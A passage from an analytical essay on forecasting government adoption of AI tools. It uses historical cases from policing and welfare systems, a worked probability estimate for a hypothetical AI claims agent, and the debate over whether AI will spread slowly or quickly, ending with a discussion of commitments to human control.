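Vendor survival matters because Geolitica's customers could not renew after the company closed. But earlier cancellations contributed to the closure, so it is a poor independent predictor of spread. Tampa gave up FaceIt even though its maker was still upgrading the software. A vendor's exit can also help a different tool spread. StateScoop's *To avoid bias and reduce crime, police turn to license plate readers* describes departments that chose plate readers as facial recognition services shut down.

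Fourteen tools are too few to give any of the seven candidate predictors a reliable weight. Seven yes-or-no predictors allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so many different explanations would fit the table equally well. The seventh candidate, evidence that the tool works, needs a closer look.

### Did evidence make a difference?

A lack of results helped end live facial recognition in Tampa and PredPol in several departments. Evidence might also explain the early spread of body cameras, since Rialto's favourable trial was the best-known study when departments began to buy them.

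The Washington trial found no effect, but its results came too late to influence the roughly half of agencies that already had cameras. Adoption then rose to between 80 and 90 percent, and the agencies that bought cameras during that rise could have read the results.

Plate readers are a second example. Besides the Mesa trial, which found no fall in car thefts, Strom cites George Mason University researchers who also found no appreciable effect and worried about how quickly police were buying the devices. Few agencies seem to look for such evidence themselves. *Policing by algorithm* (Lipton, 2020) reported that none of more than 50 agencies surveyed said they had examined whether their data-driven policing was effective.

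Newer AI tools show the same gap. Some police departments use AI to draft reports, and early adopters say it saves a lot of time. Two studies that assigned the tool at random did not find such savings, according to the National Policing Institute, an American research organisation, but officers and supervisors still thought well of it.

Trials usually measure average outcomes, such as the number of car thefts. Tools that gave staff individual results they could notice, such as a recovered car, spread even when trials found no change in those averages. Gunshot detection is a partial exception. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, a state agency, reports that research has found the sensors accurate but has not established their effect on gun violence. In 2020, 24 percent of the largest sheriffs' offices used the sensors regularly, compared with 4 percent of all sheriffs' offices.

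A very large measured benefit may still help a tool spread. In the city nudge trials, the adoption rate was 17 percent for the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38 percent for the third with the largest, though DellaVigna and colleagues could not rule out chance. Overall, trial evidence seems to predict adoption only weakly, but the lack of any result that staff can see predicts abandonment fairly well.

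### Tools that came back

Abandoned types of tools often came back into use. British police began trials of live facial recognition 13 years after Tampa gave it up, Los Angeles County adopted child-protection scores after rejecting an earlier system, and New Orleans partly reversed its ban on facial recognition after two years.

Crime mapping, in which software plots reported crimes on a map, had a similar history on a larger scale. One analysis that Strom cites found that 48 percent of smaller American agencies using it had stopped within two years, compared with 2.7 percent of larger ones. Agencies blamed technical problems and a shortage of trained staff. *Adoption of Computerized Crime Mapping by Municipal Police Departments in New Jersey* (Chamard, 2004) found that only 13.8 percent of 347 departments had adopted it by the end of 2002. Yet 31 percent of agencies nationally used mapping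 software in 2014, and 66 percent of sheriffs' offices did in 2020. A forecaster who saw so many small agencies quit would have had good reason to expect its use to decline.

The abandoned tools that came back had mostly failed because of fixable problems, such as inaccurate software, a secret formula or a lack of training. Robodebt and SyRI, which courts found unlawful, have not returned in the same form. Revivals attract more attention than tools that stay abandoned, so the share of abandoned tools that return is probably much lower than these examples suggest.

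## Forecasting the deployment of advanced AI from today's pilots

When an agency starts testing an AI tool, a forecaster usually wants to know whether the tool will become a normal part of government work. The earlier cases suggest splitting that into four questions:

1. **Survival:** Does the pilot lead to a working system that the agency keeps?
2. **Scaling:** Does the agency extend the system from the trial to the whole organisation?
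3. **Copying:** Do other agencies adopt it?
4. **Depth:** Does it do much of the relevant work?

Each of the four questions has stopped some tools. Oregon's algorithm for returning foster children to their homes never got past its pilot, Britain's Verify connected far fewer services than planned, most Dutch cities never used SyRI, and Kentucky's risk scores had little lasting effect on judges' decisions. Each question arises only if the answer to the one before is yes, so a forecaster can estimate how often the answer to each is yes and multiply the four rates.

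### A claims agent in three agencies

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, could take over much of the work of benefits offices. Brookings found that just over half (17) of the AI uses the US Social Security Administration listed in 2025 supported public services and benefits processing.

Suppose three agencies began testing an AI claims agent in 2026. It reads each application, gathers the person's records, checks them against the rules and drafts a decision. The task is to estimate the chance that by 2036 at least half of similar agencies will use the agent for most of the work on claims. The table gives a low and a high rate for each question, taken from the earlier cases.

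| Question | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 9%: 19% of federal AI pilots go into use, and 48% of working systems last five years | 61%: 64% of pilots go into use, and 96% last five years, as with Flock's plate readers |
| Scaling | 36%: Chinese policy experiments without a rollout timetable that went national | 90%: police agencies with body cameras that gave them to all officers or all staff |
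| Copying | 17%: police technologies that at least half of agencies used in 2014 (3 of 18) | 56%: the same count for large agencies only (10 of 18) |
| Depth | 17%: tools that clearly did most of the work they were meant for (2 of 12) | 42%: a generous count of the same tools (5 of 12) |

The depth rates are the least reliable. Of the 14 tools compared earlier, 12 have some evidence on depth, and only body cameras and Robodebt clearly did their intended job in most cases. The generous count adds websites, online tax payment and staff chatbots, which may eventually do so too. The low survival rate could also be too high for some agencies, since Veterans Affairs retired 31 percent of its listed AI uses in one year.

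For one agency, the chance that the agent survives and scales is 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03, at the low rates and 0.61 × 0.90, or about 0.55, at the high ones. With three independent trials, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

Low: 1 − (1 − 0.03)³ ≈ 0.09

High: 1 − (1 − 0.55)³ ≈ 0.91

Multiplying by the rates for copying and depth gives the rest of the forecast. The middle column uses the midpoint of each pair of rates.

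| Outcome | Low rates | Midpoints | High rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three agencies uses the agent throughout | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| At least half of similar agencies also adopt it | 2% | 19% | 51% |
| It also does most of the work on claims | 0.3% | 6% | 21% |

The high forecast for the final outcome is about 70 times the low one. The four rates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but they are probably correlated, because a tool that works well is more likely to pass every stage. The three trials are not really independent either, because they would face similar laws, and a court ruling like the one against SyRI could end them all. If they succeeded or failed together, the range in the first row would be 3 to 55 percent.

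The table is still useful. A forecaster using the heuristic would expect the agent to spread, but even the highest rates give only about a 50% chance that half of similar agencies will adopt it. The forecaster can narrow the range by checking for the features that distinguished earlier tools that spread from those that didn't. For example, the high rates are more suitable if the agent is part of case-management software that the agencies already use, the budget has money for it, and lawyers have approved it in writing.

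### The argument that past lags will hold

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They expect AI, like electricity, to have profound but gradual effects. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They describe four stages: a company develops a model, someone builds a product from it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt.

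Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, so a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the failure to modernise it has been very costly. The delays to the hospital scan readers also fit this argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on evidence from tools much like those courts and welfare offices use. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, including scores for criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They thought safety was a major reason, because complex models are harder to test for every situation. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds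 of cases in hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from the AI Futures Project, quotes their prediction that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

American federal rules also add delays. Brookings cites security approvals, which assess a system at one point in time, so a major change usually requires a new assessment. An agency that wants to survey the public about a tool may wait six to nine months for permission. Liability is a particular problem for an AI agent that handles claims. If it suggests refusing a benefit, officials may be unable to explain or reproduce its reasoning for an auditor or, presumably, in an appeal.

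Some people who reject the essay's conclusions accept this part of it. According to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI as Normal Technology*, Thompson (2026) agrees in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's economic effects have so far looked like those of earlier technologies. But he thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary government measures, such as restricting what companies may release. Such measures would probably slow adoption further.

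### The argument that AI will spread faster

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects rapid improvement in AI to transform the world within about a decade. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group argues that they studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can simply ask a chatbot for advice. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

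Staff chatbots reached large agencies within about two years, largely through software that the agencies already had or could get for almost nothing. A caseworker can ask one about a difficult claim without any new purchase, and an inventory of official systems would not record that use. But an AI agent that processes claims needs permission to open confidential records and enter decisions in the payment system, which a caseworker cannot grant. General-purpose models may therefore spread quickly through benefit offices as advisers but slowly as agents that decide claims.

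The two camps also disagree about how fast AI can learn from experience. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's idea that AI systems must fail in real conditions to improve, which takes time and needs people willing to be guinea pigs. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a slow pace is a weakness of current AI and not a law of nature. For benefit claims, the public's willingness may matter more than the speed of learning, because the agent's mistakes would leave some people wrongly refused money, however few examples it needed.

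Another critic, oliviahelens, objects to the comparison itself in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that does not show it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The same objection applies to the worked forecast, whose rates come from cameras, letters and older software.

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which shows where they disagree. (*AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress.) Both sides expected AI to spread gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. The three AI 2027 forecasters who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. All three dates fall before 2036, so if these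 forecasters are right, the rates in the worked forecast would stop applying partway through.

Faster spread alone would not make deep use likely. If every similar agency copied the agent, the high forecast for the final outcome would rise from 21 to about 38 percent, because the depth rate would still be 42 percent. The depth rate would also have to rise to about 55 percent for the outcome to be as likely as not.

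### Models that outgrow their pilots

Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete, or overtaken by much more capable systems, before it reaches scale. Scores on one reasoning test illustrate how fast AI can improve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The joint statement had said that AI might master that test by 2027 or 2028.

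American agencies have to plan their budgets 18 months ahead, more than twice the eight months from March to November. An agency that tested a claims agent in March and found it unreliable would have learned little about the agent it could buy in November. Its rejection would be like Tampa's rejection of facial recognition, except that the software might improve in months instead of 15 years.

Better models cannot fix every failed pilot, though. Of the 61 cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues list, officials had doubted that 31 worked. The other 30 had no such doubts on record, so a more accurate model would probably not have saved most of them. Replacing the model can also delay a pilot, because a major change may require a new security assessment and make the pilot's results out of date. An agency that always waits for the next model might never finish a trial.

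A high test score does not guarantee reliable work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that success on such tests means a task will be easy to automate. The AI Futures forecasters think the gap between test scores and real work is smaller, but both sides agreed that AI might still fail at ordinary tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight on a normal website. An agent that decides most claims correctly could still make errors that no trained official would.

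### Published forecasts and early results

The most detailed public forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The panel forecast AI use across all American work, not only in government.

The panel's main question about adoption was what share of US work hours generative AI would assist. The median forecasts were 4 percent in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market question based on the panel. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the 2030 figure would be below 9 percent. Members of the public expected 10 percent in 2030.

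| Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| AI assists 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030 | 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026 |
| By the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take experts 3.4 hours, with 80% success | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 | Happened in November 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis |

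The work-hours figure, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024, comes from a quarterly national survey reported in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, about 0.30 a year, AI will assist about 21 percent of work hours by the end of 2030. If the share instead rises in a straight line, it will reach about 13 percent. The experts' forecast of 18 percent falls between the two.

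The forecast for 2025 looks slightly low, since the share had already reached 4.1 percent by the end of 2024. The experts were given an early estimate of 2 percent as a starting point, which researchers later revised, so they had in effect predicted a doubling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this kind of anchoring as a weakness of expert surveys.

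The panel was much too cautious about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the task-length forecast from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model had nearly reached the level the median expert expected by the end of the year. In the same survey, experts who thought AI would match top professionals in nearly all desk work before 2100 gave a median date of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The AI Futures forecasters used a different definition, but their dates are 15 to 20 years earlier.

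Forecasts of adoption by public bodies have instead tended to be too high. Experts slightly overestimated the share of trials that American cities adopted, which was 27 percent, and local officials expected far more online services and predictive policing than arrived. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a similar split in the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of AI 2027. His 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. Few forecasting questions about workplace AI have been resolved, so it is too early to say whether the pattern applies there.

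Forecasters do not expect rapid AI progress to change the economy at once. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including staff at AI companies, expected substantial advances by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year. The typical official or private forecast was 2.0 percent.

Evidence on how deeply workers use AI also suggests caution. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that at least half of workers use it in fewer than 3 percent of job tasks. Claims processing involves a lot of record-keeping, and Epoch AI, a research group, found that only 25 percent of workers who maintain records use AI to do so, the lowest share among the ten tasks it asked about. It also found that AI rarely did most or all of a task.

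### Commitments to human control

Governments may also limit depth deliberately. The joint statement by the two camps said that current AI should not have autonomous control over government decision-making, and several political leaders took a similar position in late 2026. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). China's account of the November talks between Presidents Xi and Trump said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

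These statements do not yet bind a benefits agency. If they led to a rule that an official must approve every claim, the agent could still do most of the work, but the time officials spent on approvals would limit the gain. If checking a draft took a quarter of the time that processing the claim used to take, each official could handle at most four times as many claims, however fast the agent was. If officials had to reach their own decision before seeing the agent's, as English hospitals require of doctors who read scans, the agent would save hardly any of their time.

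A rule could also keep humans in control only on paper. In 2024 the American rules for high-risk AI covered any system that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, but since 2025 they have covered only AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Brookings found that this narrower wording led to more than half of agencies' removals of high-risk labels between the two years. Agencies also interpret the new wording differently, even within the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a use as outside the rule if its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on uses whose output was not the sole basis.

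A benefits agency could therefore let an agent draft nearly every decision and still report that officials make them. The rate at which officials override the agent would help show whether they do. Supervisors in Allegheny County overrode their child-protection tool often enough to show that people were still deciding. A rate close to zero would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be very accurate or nobody might be checking its work.
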